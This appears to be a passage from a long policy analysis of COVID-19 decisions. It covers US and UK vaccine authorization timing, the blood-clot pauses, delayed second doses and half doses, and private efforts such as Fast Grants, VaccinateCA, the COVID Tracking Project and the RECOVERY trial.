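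The slow start to vaccination that December partly supports him. Most of the doses were still unused at the end of the month, so inexperience in giving them was a tighter limit than supply. Earlier authorization would have let people start gaining that experience sooner. But for much of the following winter, production limited the number of people vaccinated, and earlier authorization would not have sped up production.

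Larger claims are harder to defend. The economist Garett Jones said that releasing the vaccine a few weeks earlier would probably have saved at least 100,000 Americans. The journalist Brendan Borrell, excerpted in Hot Air's *How many Americans died because the FDA delayed the COVID vaccines* (2022), replies that this assumes a rollout by the end of October, and nobody knows how many doses Pfizer would have had by then. He doubts that the FDA could have shortened its review by more than a week. CIDRAP's *Early US vaccine efforts may have prevented 140K COVID deaths* describes a model in which vaccines prevented about 139,000 American deaths by 9 May 2021. For Jones to be right, the extra few weeks would have had to save more than two-thirds as many people as the first five months of vaccination did. This is possible because those weeks would have come before the January peak, but it is unlikely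 with so few doses.

A compassionate use program would have been a better option than authorizing the vaccine early for everybody. Under such a program, doctors can give an unapproved product to patients in particular danger while its trials continue. Borrell, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022), reports that Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, wanted Pfizer and Moderna to apply for one, which could have covered nursing homes but never went ahead.

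A nursing-home resident who waited 21 days for the vaccine faced about a 1% risk of a death it could have prevented. That wait would have been justified only if the vaccine killed about one recipient in a hundred. The trial had all but ruled out a risk that high among its participants, though few were as frail as a nursing-home resident. A healthy 25-year-old risked much less by waiting, so no single authorization date could have been right for both.

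### The case for waiting

Many Americans feared that the government would rush a vaccine. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who would definitely or probably take one fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September. In the September survey, 78% were more worried that approval would come too fast than too slowly. In a KFF poll that month, 62% worried that the Trump administration would pressure the FDA into approving a vaccine before it was shown to be safe and effective.

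They had reasons to worry. The FDA had authorized hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 in March and later withdrawn the authorization, and Hahn had apologized for overstating the evidence for treating patients with blood plasma from people who had recovered. BioCentury's *Bourla, FDA leaders say two-month follow-up key to timing* (2020) describes how the White House held up the two-month rule for weeks. Trump complained that the rule made authorization harder. Dropping it in October would have looked like a political favor, even if the science supported doing so.

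As a rough calculation, suppose that each additional adult who accepted the vaccine had a 1 in 500 chance of being saved by it. If the delay caused 10,000 deaths, then to save as many lives by building trust, it had to persuade 5 million more people to accept the vaccine, about 2% of American adults. An increase of that size is plausible. Pew found that willingness had risen to 60% by November, although the excellent trial result could explain the rise just as well as the FDA's caution could.

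Britain's experience suggests that speed itself does not destroy trust. Hallett reports that almost 87% of adults in England had received at least one dose by July 2021, compared with about two-thirds in the United States. But British ministers, unlike their American counterparts, had not spent the autumn quarrelling with their regulator. Given the politics of that October, there is therefore a good case for the two-month rule, but a much weaker one for taking ten days longer than Britain once the companies had met it.

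### AstraZeneca's doses in storage

The FDA never authorized the AstraZeneca vaccine, even though the US government had ordered it. Some participants in the British trial had mistakenly received a half dose first, and the vaccine seemed to work better in them, which made the results hard to interpret. Britain still authorized it on 30 December 2020, but the FDA wanted the results of a separate American trial. Both trials had paused that autumn after a British participant developed inflammation of the spinal cord. The British trial resumed within days, while the FDA kept the American one on hold for more than six weeks.

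In January 2021 the economist John Cochrane, in *FDA vs. Astra-Zeneca; bureaucracy vs. evolution and exponential growth*, passed on a complaint from Marty Makary, a surgeon who later became FDA commissioner. Makary thought the FDA was punishing AstraZeneca for the dosing error by withholding a safe vaccine that cost $2 to $3 a dose and needed no freezer. In March the company reported 76% efficacy in its American trial, after the trial's monitors objected that the figure it first announced was based on outdated data.

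By then the US expected enough of the other vaccines for every adult. The clearer mistake was to keep doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which Americans weren't allowed to take. About 30 million doses sat in a plant in Ohio that March, while dozens of countries had authorized the vaccine and were short of it. The government lent about 4 million to Mexico and Canada, and in late April promised to share up to 60 million. Officials said about 10 million of those could leave once the FDA had checked their quality. Quality was a real concern because the Baltimore factory that had contaminated Janssen's vaccine also made AstraZeneca's.

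Even those 10 million doses were enough for 5 million people. If older people in a badly hit country such as Brazil faced a 50 in a million risk of dying each day, vaccinating 5 million of them a month sooner would have saved about 6,000 lives, with almost no harm to Americans.

The FDA refused because it was waiting for better evidence of efficacy. It did not know about the rare blood clots that later made its refusal look wise, so they do not count in its favor under the ex ante standard.

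### The pauses over blood clots

In March 2021 doctors in several European countries reported an unusual combination of blood clots, often in the veins of the brain, and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Germany's regulator recommended suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine on 15 March, in a statement quoted by Britain's regulator, the MHRA. France, Italy and Spain also paused its use. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency said the benefits still outweighed the risks, and most countries resumed. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which has a similar design, caused the same problem, and American officials paused it from 13 to 23 April.

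| Vaccine and date | Cases known | People vaccinated | Cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca, Germany, 15 March | 7 | 1.6 million | 4 |
| AstraZeneca, European review, 18 March | 25 | about 20 million | 1 |
| AstraZeneca, UK, 28 April | 242 | 22.6 million | about 10 |
| Johnson & Johnson, start of US pause | 6 | 6.8 million | 1 |
| Johnson & Johnson, end of US pause | 15 | 8 million | 2 |

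The British rate is the highest partly because doctors had learned by late April what to look for. About a fifth of the British patients died.

Whether the AstraZeneca vaccine was worth the risk depended heavily on age. Researchers at Cambridge's Winton Centre estimated its effects per 100,000 people when little virus was circulating. Among people in their sixties, it would prevent about 14 intensive care admissions over 16 weeks and cause 0.2 serious clots. Among people in their twenties, it would prevent 0.8 admissions and cause 1.1 clots. Britain never paused the vaccine, but in April it began offering people under 30 a different one, and in May it extended this to people under 40.

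The MHRA's closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry cites an expert witness, Daniel Prieto-Alhambra, who warned that suspending a vaccine can cause deaths among people left unprotected. He also suggested that Britain detected the clots later because continental countries had given more of the vaccine to younger people. Germany had restricted it to people under 65 until early March. That makes the German pause easier to defend, since many of those waiting were younger people at lower risk from the virus and higher risk of a clot.

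American officials also had good reason to pause because doing so quickly alerted doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. Most Americans could also get a different vaccine, though the single-dose Johnson & Johnson vaccine was especially useful for homeless people and others who were hard to reach twice.

Each pause damaged the reputation of the vaccine involved. In a YouGov poll soon after the European pause, 55% of Germans called the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe, while 77% of people in Britain still called it safe. KFF found in late April that 46% of Americans were confident in the safety of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, compared with 69% for Pfizer's and Moderna's.

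It is harder to tell whether the American pause reduced vaccination overall. Daily doses peaked in the week the pause began and then fell for months. But by mid-April most of the Americans keenest to be vaccinated had already had a dose, so daily doses would probably have fallen soon anyway. The polls also can't separate the effect of the pause from that of the clots, which would have frightened people even if officials had only issued a warning.

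## Delayed and smaller vaccine doses

For months after regulators authorized the first vaccines, almost every country had fewer doses than people who wanted them. A health service can protect more people with a limited supply, which is called dose-sparing, by postponing second doses so that more people get a first one, or by giving each person a smaller amount. In the winter of 2020–21, Britain postponed second doses, the United States refused to, and neither country tried smaller doses.

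### The arithmetic

Suppose a clinic has 100 doses of a vaccine that protects 95% of people after two doses and 80% after one. On average, giving 50 people two doses each protects 47.5 of them, while giving 100 people one dose each protects 80.

Single doses protect more people whenever the efficacy of one dose, *e*₁, is more than half the efficacy of two, *e*₂.

That rule assumes everybody faces the same risk, which is wrong when clinics start with the oldest. A first dose adds 80 percentage points of protection and a second adds 15, so a dose is better used as a second dose only if the person waiting for it is more than 5.3 times as likely to die of COVID-19 as the person who would otherwise get a first dose. The risk of dying from an infection rises about tenfold for every 20 years of age, so this corresponds to an age gap of about 15 years. Delaying an 85-year-old's second dose is therefore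 worthwhile if it gives an 80-year-old a first dose, but not if it gives one to a 60-year-old.

The answer also depends on how much protection fades. If one-dose protection falls steadily from 80% to 20% during a 12-week delay, it averages 50%, and single doses are only slightly better. If it falls to zero, it averages 40%, and single doses are worse.

Delaying second doses helps less if supply is about to grow. In the example, it protects 32.5 more people only while the shortage lasts, which might be 12 weeks or just two weeks, but rebooking appointments takes the same effort either way. Delay doesn't help at all if clinics already have more vaccine than they can inject, as many American clinics did at the end of December 2020.

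Half doses follow a similar rule. A hundred full doses make 200 half doses, enough to give 100 people two each. If two half doses protect 80% of people, the clinic again protects 80 people instead of 47.5. In general, dividing each dose by *k* helps if the smaller dose keeps more than 1/*k* of the efficacy. Everyone still completes the course on time, but clinics must give twice as many injections. If protection from half doses fades faster, people need a booster sooner, which matters less if vaccine is plentiful by then.

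### Britain's decision

Pfizer had tested two doses three weeks apart. Britain's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) discussed a longer gap on 30 November 2020, before the country had authorized any vaccine. Lim (2025), the committee's chair for COVID-19, says in *Third Witness Statement of Wei Shen Lim* that modelling suggested a longer gap could double the number of people with one dose in the short term.

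The committee often recommends schedules that differ from a vaccine's label. But Lim told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a mass program could not legally depart from the label of a vaccine that had only temporary authorization.

The more contagious Alpha variant then sent cases up sharply, and on 22 December the committee agreed to a gap of up to 12 weeks between doses for both the Pfizer and AstraZeneca vaccines. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he and his deputy spoke to Pfizer on the evening of 29 December. He recalled that the company understood the case but "could not endorse" the change. The next day the MHRA removed the legal obstacle by rewording the Pfizer label to put the second dose "at least" three weeks after the first, and the UK Chief Medical Officers announced the new policy.

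JCVI's *Optimising the COVID-19 vaccination programme for maximum short-term impact* (2021) gives the trial data behind the advice. In Pfizer's trial, 39 people in the vaccine group and 82 in the placebo group fell ill between the first and second doses, an efficacy of 52%. Most of the vaccinated cases came soon after the injection, before the vaccine could work. Between days 15 and 21, efficacy was 89% (confidence interval 52% to 97%). One dose of AstraZeneca's vaccine had an efficacy of 73% after three weeks (49% to 86%).

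Even the cautious estimate of 52% is more than half of 95%, so giving one dose to twice as many people came out slightly ahead. But nearly everyone in Pfizer's trial had a second dose at three weeks, so the trial could not show whether protection from one dose would last 12 weeks. To judge that, the committee relied on experience with other vaccines, where a longer gap usually strengthens the response to the second dose.

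Many doctors were angry. Richard Vautrey of the British Medical Association, quoted in The BMJ's *Covid-19 vaccination*, said it would take five staff about a week to contact 2,000 elderly or vulnerable patients. He wanted clinics to honor existing bookings. Whitty and his colleagues replied in a letter to the profession that for every 1,000 people who had a second dose in January, 1,000 others would go without a first. Independent SAGE (2021), a group of scientists who often criticized the government, called the decision "finely balanced" and justifiable only alongside a serious effort to suppress infections.

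### Why American officials refused

The FDA (2021) rejected both longer gaps between doses and half doses on 4 January. It said people were misreading the trials, because 98% of Pfizer's participants and 92% of Moderna's had received two doses on schedule. Most of the few who had not were followed too briefly to show how long protection from one dose lasts. Pfizer said it had no data on protection from a single dose beyond 21 days.

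In March, Anthony Fauci gave more reasons to keep the two-dose schedule in Anchorage Daily News' *US must stick with 2-shot strategy for Pfizer and Moderna vaccines* (2021). He said that one dose might not protect against new variants, and that changing the plan would make sceptical Americans more sceptical. He also expected supply to catch up with demand very soon, since Pfizer and Moderna had promised 220 million doses by the end of the month. He had discussed this with Whitty, and they agreed that both countries' approaches were reasonable. Roll Call's *Fauci sticks with two-dose vaccine regimen* (2021) reports that other American experts disagreed, including Michael Osterholm, who had advised President Biden.

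Fauci's point about supply was good in March but would have been much weaker in January. By 1 March, about 50 million Americans had received at least one dose, and half of them had received two. If clinics had used those 25 million second doses as first doses, about 75 million people would have had some protection instead of 50 million. *Evaluation of COVID-19 vaccination strategies with a delayed second dose* (Moghadas, Vilches and colleagues, 2021) estimated that a delay of at least nine weeks would prevent about 0.3 deaths per 10,000 people, or roughly 10,000 deaths in a country the size of the United States.

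European regulators moved in the opposite direction from Britain's. EMA's *Clarification of Comirnaty dosage interval* (2021) changed the dosing interval on the Pfizer label from "at least 21 days" to three weeks on 28 January.

Canada allowed a longer gap between doses than Britain, up to 16 weeks. Its advisers recommended longer gaps for all two-dose vaccines in March 2021. By then, data from several countries showed that one dose gave 70 to 80% protection for up to two months, according to *Understanding the COVID-19 Vaccine Policy Terrain in Ontario Canada*. Officials expected the change to cut deaths by 7.5 to 9.7% over a year. They exempted people in long-term care, who had the most to gain from a second dose.

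### What later evidence showed

The longer gap between doses, which had not been tested in advance, produced a stronger immune response than the tested schedule. In a study described by Newcastle University (2021), health workers who waited an average of 70 days for their second Pfizer dose had more antibodies than those who waited 24. In people over 80, the antibody response was 3.5 times as high after a long gap, according to *Shooting at a Moving Target*. In February 2022 the CDC advised that eight weeks might be better for many Americans, partly because a longer gap seemed to reduce the risk of heart inflammation in young men.

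Antibodies fell between the doses, as sceptics had predicted, and in the Newcastle study they fell a lot. Protection against severe illness held up better. The UK government reported early British data suggesting that one Pfizer dose cut hospital admissions and deaths by over 75%.

The Delta variant weakened the case for delaying second doses. British health officials estimated in May 2021 that one dose prevented 33% of symptomatic Delta infections and two Pfizer doses prevented 88%. Since 33% is less than half of 88%, giving two people one dose each would prevent fewer infections than giving one person both doses, at least for milder illness. Britain shortened the gap between doses to eight weeks that month.

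Fauci had also warned that partly protected people might help resistant variants evolve, as FDAnews' *Fauci Warns Against Delaying Second Shots* reports. This was plausible, but unvaccinated people catch the virus more often, and every infection is another chance for it to mutate. Alpha and Delta appeared before many people anywhere had been vaccinated, and scientists first detected Omicron in southern Africa, where few people were vaccinated. Nobody has traced a major variant to Britain's policy, though it would be hard to rule out that the policy contributed to one.

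The fears about confusion and trust mostly did not come true in Britain, where uptake stayed high, but Americans already trusted their government's handling of vaccines less than Britons trusted theirs.

The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from Imai, Rawson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the effect of delaying the second COVID-19 vaccine dose in England*. They fitted a model to English data on infections, antibodies and hospital patients up to September 2021, then ran it again with a three-week gap between doses. In the model, the longer gap prevented 58,000 of 291,000 hospital admissions and 10,100 of 64,800 deaths. Keeling, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting*, used a separate model and estimated that the delay prevented 32,000 to 72,000 admissions and 4,000 to 9,000 deaths.

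Both models probably exaggerate the benefit because, like the global estimate of 19.8 million lives saved, they assume that the public and ministers would not have become more cautious if more people had fallen ill. *The impact of prioritisation and dosing intervals*, which modelled a slower European rollout, found a smaller benefit, with a 12-week gap reducing deaths by 4% and slightly increasing infections.

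The benefit came later than Whitty and his colleagues had promised. They had said protection would be greatest over the next two or three months, but Imai and colleagues found that the longer gap led to more deaths among older people in the spring of 2021, and fewer only when Delta arrived in the summer. By mid-February, Britain had offered a first dose to everyone over 70. After that, people in their eighties were waiting for second doses while people in their fifties and sixties got their first, which is the bad trade described above.

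The decision of 30 December was right on the evidence available, but Britain kept to it too rigidly. It could have brought forward second doses for the oldest people in late February. It also got lucky, because nobody in December knew that Delta was coming.

A randomized trial could have replaced much of this modelling. *Re-examining SARS-CoV-2 vaccine targeting and dose separation in England*, by Keeling's team on Springer Nature Communities, calls such a trial highly unethical in an emergency, but the trial it refers to would also have varied which groups got vaccinated first. A trial that only randomly assigned people to a three-week or 12-week gap between doses would have been much easier to defend, because experts disagreed at the time about which gap was better.

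### Half doses

Moderna had already compared doses of 50 and 100 micrograms in a trial of 600 adults, and two injections of either dose produced similar antibody levels. On 3 January 2021 Moncef Slaoui, Operation Warp Speed's chief scientist, suggested giving half doses to people aged 18 to 55, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *FDA pushes back on suggestion to alter COVID-19 vaccine dosing*. The FDA's Stephen Hahn and Peter Marks, the head of its vaccine division, rejected the idea the next day.

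Their argument was reasonable, because in January nobody knew how closely antibody levels tracked protection. By May, researchers comparing several vaccines had found that antibody levels tracked it well.

Benjamin Cowling and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that year that smaller doses could reduce deaths even if they protected each person somewhat less. Witold Więcek, Alex Tabarrok and colleagues estimated in *Testing fractional doses of COVID-19 vaccines* (2022) that half or quarter doses of some vaccines could have added 450 million to 1.55 billion doses a month to the world's supply in 2021. They accepted that the evidence was inconclusive and mainly wanted governments to fund trials, which would cost very little compared with the possible benefit.

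A few trials took place, but too late to help with the worst shortages. In Belgium, researchers gave adults two-thirds of the usual Pfizer dose and found somewhat lower antibody levels, so the smaller dose did not meet the trial's standard for being as good as the full one. In Mongolia, half-dose Pfizer boosters did about as well as full ones in people first vaccinated with AstraZeneca or Sinopharm. The Brazilian city of Viana gave half doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine to thousands of adults in 2021, and researchers reported similar protection against moderate and severe illness. Viana did not assign the doses at random, which makes that result less reliable.

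Moderna's booster, which the FDA authorized in October 2021, was a half dose. This doesn't prove that half doses would have worked for people with no immunity, since a booster only has to strengthen immunity that already exists. Rich countries had plenty of vaccine by then, but poorer countries did not, and they would have gained the most from learning early whether half doses worked.

### Yellow fever and mpox

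Health authorities had used much smaller doses before. In 2016 yellow fever spread from Angola to the Democratic Republic of the Congo and threatened Kinshasa, a city of more than 10 million people. The world's emergency vaccine stockpile normally held about 6 million doses. With WHO's support, health workers gave one-fifth doses to more than 7 million people in Kinshasa in about two weeks.

WHO's advisers relied on a handful of antibody studies. Researchers followed 716 of the people vaccinated in Kinshasa, and 98% of those who had lacked antibodies before vaccination had them a month later. Even so, WHO did not accept a fractional dose as proof of vaccination for international travel.

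A reduced dose is more likely to work with yellow fever vaccine than with an mRNA vaccine. Yellow fever vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that multiplies in the body, and a standard dose usually contains far more virus than the required minimum. The Kinshasa campaign was therefore good evidence that a fractional-dose campaign is practical, but it was only weak evidence that a fifth of a Pfizer dose would work.

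Mpox, a disease related to smallpox, is the closer comparison because the same American agency, the FDA, made the decision. In the summer of 2022 mpox spread mainly among men who have sex with men, and the vaccine ran short. On 9 August the FDA authorized a fifth of the usual dose for adults, injected into the skin instead of beneath it. This turned about 440,000 vials into as many as 2.2 million doses. The main evidence was a 2015 study of about 500 people in which the small dose produced antibody levels similar to those from the standard dose. A CDC study later estimated that two small doses prevented 80% of cases and two standard doses 89%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

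| Proposal | Evidence at the time | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever, one-fifth doses, 2016 | A few antibody studies | WHO supported it |
| COVID-19, 12-week gap, 2020 | Efficacy for about three weeks after one dose | Britain accepted it, the US refused |
| COVID-19, half doses of Moderna, 2021 | Antibody results from 600 adults | The US refused |
| Mpox, one-fifth doses, 2022 | Antibody results from about 500 adults | The US accepted it |

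### Why institutions differed

Peter Marks still ran the FDA's vaccine division in 2022, and the evidence he accepted for smaller mpox doses was no stronger than the evidence he had rejected for smaller Moderna doses. He did have more reason for caution with Moderna, because its full dose had an efficacy of about 94% in a large trial and a smaller dose could easily have been worse. No trial had measured how well any dose of the mpox vaccine prevented the disease in people, so reducing the dose put less known protection at risk. But this difference shouldn't matter much if most people would otherwise get no vaccine.

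Britain's regulator reworded a label within days so that the vaccine committee's advice could take effect. In the United States, clinics had to sign an agreement with the CDC to follow the FDA's authorization, and a clinic that used its own schedule risked losing its protection from lawsuits. No state or hospital could try a different schedule without legal risk, even if its own experts thought it would save lives.

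Fear of blame may explain some of the rest, as it does with authorization dates. American officials risked little blame for following the label in January 2021, but during the mpox outbreak the shortage had become a scandal, so they faced criticism for doing nothing. British officials shared the risk of blame, since an expert committee gave the advice and four chief medical officers signed it.

No one in the American system was responsible for finding out whether less vaccine would be enough. The FDA called new schedules and half doses "reasonable questions" for clinical trials, but said it would wait for manufacturers to produce the data. Więcek and colleagues point out that manufacturers had little commercial reason to run such trials, since they sold vaccine by the dose and would gain nothing by showing that half a dose was enough. The NIH could have funded a trial, as Britain's government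 did to compare four-week and 12-week gaps between doses. In the British trial, whose results Keeling and colleagues used, the longer gap led to 1.4 times as many antibodies for Pfizer's vaccine and 2.4 times as many for AstraZeneca's.

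## Fast Grants and other efforts outside government

American officials left many useful jobs undone, including testing smaller vaccine doses. Private groups took on some of them. They funded research within days, counted the country's tests and cases, and phoned pharmacies to ask whether they had vaccine.

### How Fast Grants worked

Fortune (2023) reports that Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen decided in a five-minute phone call in March 2020 to start a fund for COVID-19 research. They had found leading virologists waiting to hear whether they could use their existing federal grants to study the new virus. The fund, Fast Grants, opened on 7 April, about ten days after the founders had the idea. Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* names the bioengineer Patrick Hsu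 as the third founder.

The founders write in a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021) that the application took less than 30 minutes and that they promised a decision within 48 hours. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000, according to Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*. Applicants had to run an academic laboratory and already be working on a project that could help within six months. Recipients could spend the money on any COVID-19 research, as long as they published openly and sent a short monthly update.

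About 20 scientists, most of them early in their careers, reviewed the applications to Fast Grants. At least three read each application that won funding, but they did not have to agree, because the founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers strongly favored. Fast Grants had turned down nearly 4,000 applications within eight days of its launch, according to Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants, a project of Emergent Ventures against Covid-19, status update* (2020). In all, it received more than 6,000 applications, raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, averaging about $190,000.

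The founders estimate that each reviewer spent 20 to 40 hours on the work, which means the whole panel spent a combined four to eight minutes on each application. Fast Grants could fund experiments this quickly because universities and public funders, which move more slowly, had already vetted the applicants, equipped their laboratories and paid for their earlier work. Many of the grants went to top-20 universities. Such brief review would have been reckless with unknown applicants.

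The founders say the NIH typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application. In May 2020, the press office at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that the NIH had not yet funded any COVID-19 proposals from the university's researchers.

The comparison slightly overstates Fast Grants' advantage. The NIH figure is for ordinary grants, and from July, once the obvious projects were under way, Fast Grants allowed itself up to 14 days to decide. The National Science Foundation already let its staff award up to $200,000 for urgent research without outside review. In late April the NIH launched a $1.5 billion program for new COVID-19 tests, five days after Congress provided the money. Public agencies could therefore move fast for particular purposes, but in early April a virologist with a good idea had few places to seek funding.

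One grant went to a team at Yale that showed saliva tests could work as well as swabs taken from deep in the nose. Swabs and the staff trained to use them were scarce then. Yale's own School of Public Health had not been able to fund the project in time. Other grants helped laboratories increase American sequencing of new variants roughly sixfold around the start of 2021.

The trials of repurposed drugs had mixed results. The founders reported early signs that one cheap generic drug cut hospital admissions by about 40%. This was probably the antidepressant fluvoxamine, which Fast Grants helped test in Brazil. In the final results, 11% of patients on the drug needed a hospital transfer or a long stay in emergency care, compared with 16% on placebo. The FDA declined to authorize it, and later American trials found no clear benefit. The Brazilian project also found that ivermectin, a drug many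 people were already taking for COVID-19, did not help.

### Would the research have happened anyway?

In 2021 the founders asked recipients how much the grants had sped up their work. Of those who answered, 64% said the work would not have happened without the money, and 32% said it had moved forward by a few months. In the same survey, 57% said they spent over a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely.

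The 64% is weak evidence. Everyone who answered had received money from the people asking, and the founders do not report how many answered. They also had no comparison group. Reviewers had scored thousands of applications, so the founders could easily have compared projects that barely won with projects that barely lost. If most of the projects that barely lost went ahead a few months later with other money, the grants mainly saved time.

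The founders concede that most recipients might have found funding eventually. Their best guess is that Fast Grants sped up some important work by perhaps six months, and they accept that the program did not affect when vaccines arrived.

Fast Grants did not have to achieve much to be worth its $50 million. If the pandemic cost the world $500 billion a month, the world lost $50 million in less than five minutes.

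### Counting cases

On 4 March 2020 Alexis Madrigal and Robinson Meyer, journalists at *The Atlantic*, emailed every American state to ask how many people it had tested. The CDC had stopped publishing a national figure, they explain in The Atlantic's *Why the Pandemic Experts Failed* (2021). Within days they helped found the COVID Tracking Project, whose volunteers collected each state's figures for tests, cases, hospital patients and deaths every day for a year. The project had more than 800 volunteers and staff, according to UCSF Library's *The COVID Tracking Project Archive*.

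The founders of The COVID Tracking Project assumed that the government had better data and hoped to embarrass it into publishing them. When the White House reproduced one of their charts, they realized that officials were relying on the project's volunteers. More than 1,000 academic papers cited the project, according to its *Our Analysis*.

Our World in Data, a research group based at Oxford University and a partner charity, did similar work for the whole world. It began compiling national testing figures in the spring of 2020 and noted whether each country counted people tested or samples tested. By April 2021 its vaccination data covered 169 countries.

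Both groups could only collect what governments published. By March 2021 Americans were taking an estimated 4 million rapid antigen tests a day, but states reported far fewer, so nobody knew how many were positive. The project's founders most trusted the federal figures for hospital patients, because nearly all hospitals submitted them under a government requirement that volunteers had no power to impose.

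Madrigal said in NPR's *Why A Major COVID-19 Tracking Project Is Shutting Down* (2021) that the project's work belonged in the federal government. He also accused the Trump administration of suppressing some of the data it had.

### Finding the vaccine

In mid-January 2021, California reported that it had used only 27% of the vaccine doses it had received, while people were phoning dozens of clinics to find a dose. Patrick McKenzie, an American software specialist living in Japan, suggested on Twitter that somebody build a website listing where the vaccine was available. He became chief executive of the resulting charity, VaccinateCA, and tells its history in *The story of VaccinateCA* (Works in Progress, 2022).

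Volunteers phoned pharmacists and asked whether a 65-year-old could get the vaccine there, and how. On the first day, about 70 volunteers made 125 calls and found 24 places that had the vaccine. Official records were often less accurate, because they might show that a hospital group's central warehouse had received a shipment but not which of its clinics had received the doses.

The calls also uncovered mistakes. Thirteen pharmacies in San Bernardino County had vaccine but no appointments because the county's booking site did not list them. A pharmacist found out when a VaccinateCA caller mentioned it, and the county fixed the problem in about half an hour. McKenzie estimates that this freed more than 500 doses.

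In March, Google began using VaccinateCA's data, which raised the number of Californian sites Google could reliably list from 127 to about 5,000. By late May, VaccinateCA was tracking more than 75,000 locations across the country. It had raised $1.2 million and employed about ten people. California's official booking system cost more than $50 million in 2021, though it also had to handle appointments.

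In Complex Systems' *That time we accidentally created national healthcare infrastructure, with Dave Kasten*, McKenzie says that the effort probably saved a few thousand lives. In his essay, he assumes that getting people vaccinated earlier saves one life for every 10,000 days gained in total. This would require the people vaccinated to have had a daily risk of death of at least 100 in a million, about 12 times the American average in December 2020. That risk is plausible for very old people in January, but daily deaths fell by roughly three-quarters between then and mid-April, and Google did not start using the data until March.

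Helping one person find a dose also does little to speed up vaccination overall if somebody else would have taken that dose the same day. An estimate of a few hundred lives saved is therefore easier to defend than a few thousand, though nobody has measured the number. Even if the effort saved 100 lives, it would have cost only $12,000 per life.

### The RECOVERY trial

Public institutions could also be fast. RECOVERY, the British trial that found dexamethasone reduced deaths, began with £2.1 million of public money. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after the researchers submitted their plan, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*.

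*Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) explains how the researchers made the trial simple enough for overworked hospitals to run. Patients received a three-page leaflet, and staff trained themselves in 20 minutes. A computer assigned each patient at random to a treatment or to usual care alone. Staff filled in one page at the start and another when the patient died, went home or reached 28 days. National health records, which identify each patient by a single number, supplied most of the other data.

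Doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. That can bias judgments about whether a patient feels better, but it matters much less when the main outcome is death.

By 8 June the trial had enrolled 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. The researchers announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June. The comparison included 6,425 patients, and the table shows the published share who died within 28 days.

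| Help with breathing at the start | Dexamethasone | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients treated on ventilators, and one for every 34 on oxygen. It did not help patients who were breathing without support, and may have harmed them. This is probably because the drug suppresses the immune system, which helps when the immune reaction is damaging the lungs but not when the body is still fighting the virus. Doctors could not have learned which patients to treat without data from thousands of them.

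RECOVERY also found that hydroxychloroquine and the HIV drug combination lopinavir–ritonavir did not work, which spared later patients useless treatment.

### Trials too small to give an answer

Suppose a share *p*₁ of untreated patients die and a share *p*₂ of treated ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

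If a drug cuts deaths from 20% to 15%, the answer is about 900. For dexamethasone's overall effect, it is about 3,700.

Most researchers planned far smaller trials. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* found 689 planned, running or finished trials in the first 100 days, with a median target of 120 participants. A trial with 60 patients in each group would fail about nine times in ten to detect a drug that prevented a quarter of deaths. Of the 689 trials, 110 tested hydroxychloroquine alone. By early July only 35 had finished. Together they had 3,071 participants, fewer than a third of the number RECOVERY had already enrolled.

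Fretheim (2021) defends small trials in *COVID-19: underpowered randomised trials, or no randomised trials?*, arguing that researchers can pool their results and that for many public health measures the alternative is no trial at all. This argument is good for mask trials, which need enormous numbers of people, but weaker for hospital drugs, because many of the small trials tested treatments that large trials were already testing. Pooling also requires results, and *External control arms* reports that about 30% of the early randomized trials had not begun recruiting by October 2020. Fast Grants paid for a platform at Johns Hopkins to help researchers running small trials share their plans and data.

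### Resilience or inadequacy?

Optimists can point out that adequacy describes a whole society, including people outside government. If volunteers take a cheap, known action in time, the society has acted. These groups also had little prospect of profit, so poor incentives do not always leave a problem unsolved.

The founders of Fast Grants say that they made the most obvious bets and that the unusual part was having a way to pay for them. They attribute this to a shortage of administrators with flexible budgets and the freedom to use them. VaccinateCA depended even more on luck, since it began with one person's tweet a month after the first vaccinations. Nobody knows how many similar gaps went unfilled because no one noticed them.

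These efforts were not easy, though. McKenzie could phone technology executives for favors, but from the second week on he still spent about half his time raising money and dealing with funders. Private groups also had freedoms that governments lack. Fast Grants put speed ahead of fairness between applicants, which would be harder for an agency spending tax money. VaccinateCA could publish whatever a pharmacist told it, whereas federal officials had promised some pharmacy chains not to show their stock.

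On balance, the governments involved did badly, at least on work that needed only modest sums and a willingness to ask questions. Private groups provided some resilience, but it was narrow because they could not give themselves legal permission to act. The Seattle Flu Study was able to find the virus but could not continue testing for it. 1Day Sooner could recruit volunteers for challenge trials, but it had no power to start a trial. The founders of Fast Grants funded several American drug trials and were disappointed that very few took place, mainly because university ethics boards were slow to approve them.

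Money also limited efforts outside government. Operation Warp Speed committed about 600 times as much as Fast Grants raised. A charity also could not have copied the RECOVERY trial without Britain's hospitals, national health records and chief medical officers, who urged doctors to enroll patients instead of trying unproven drugs outside trials.

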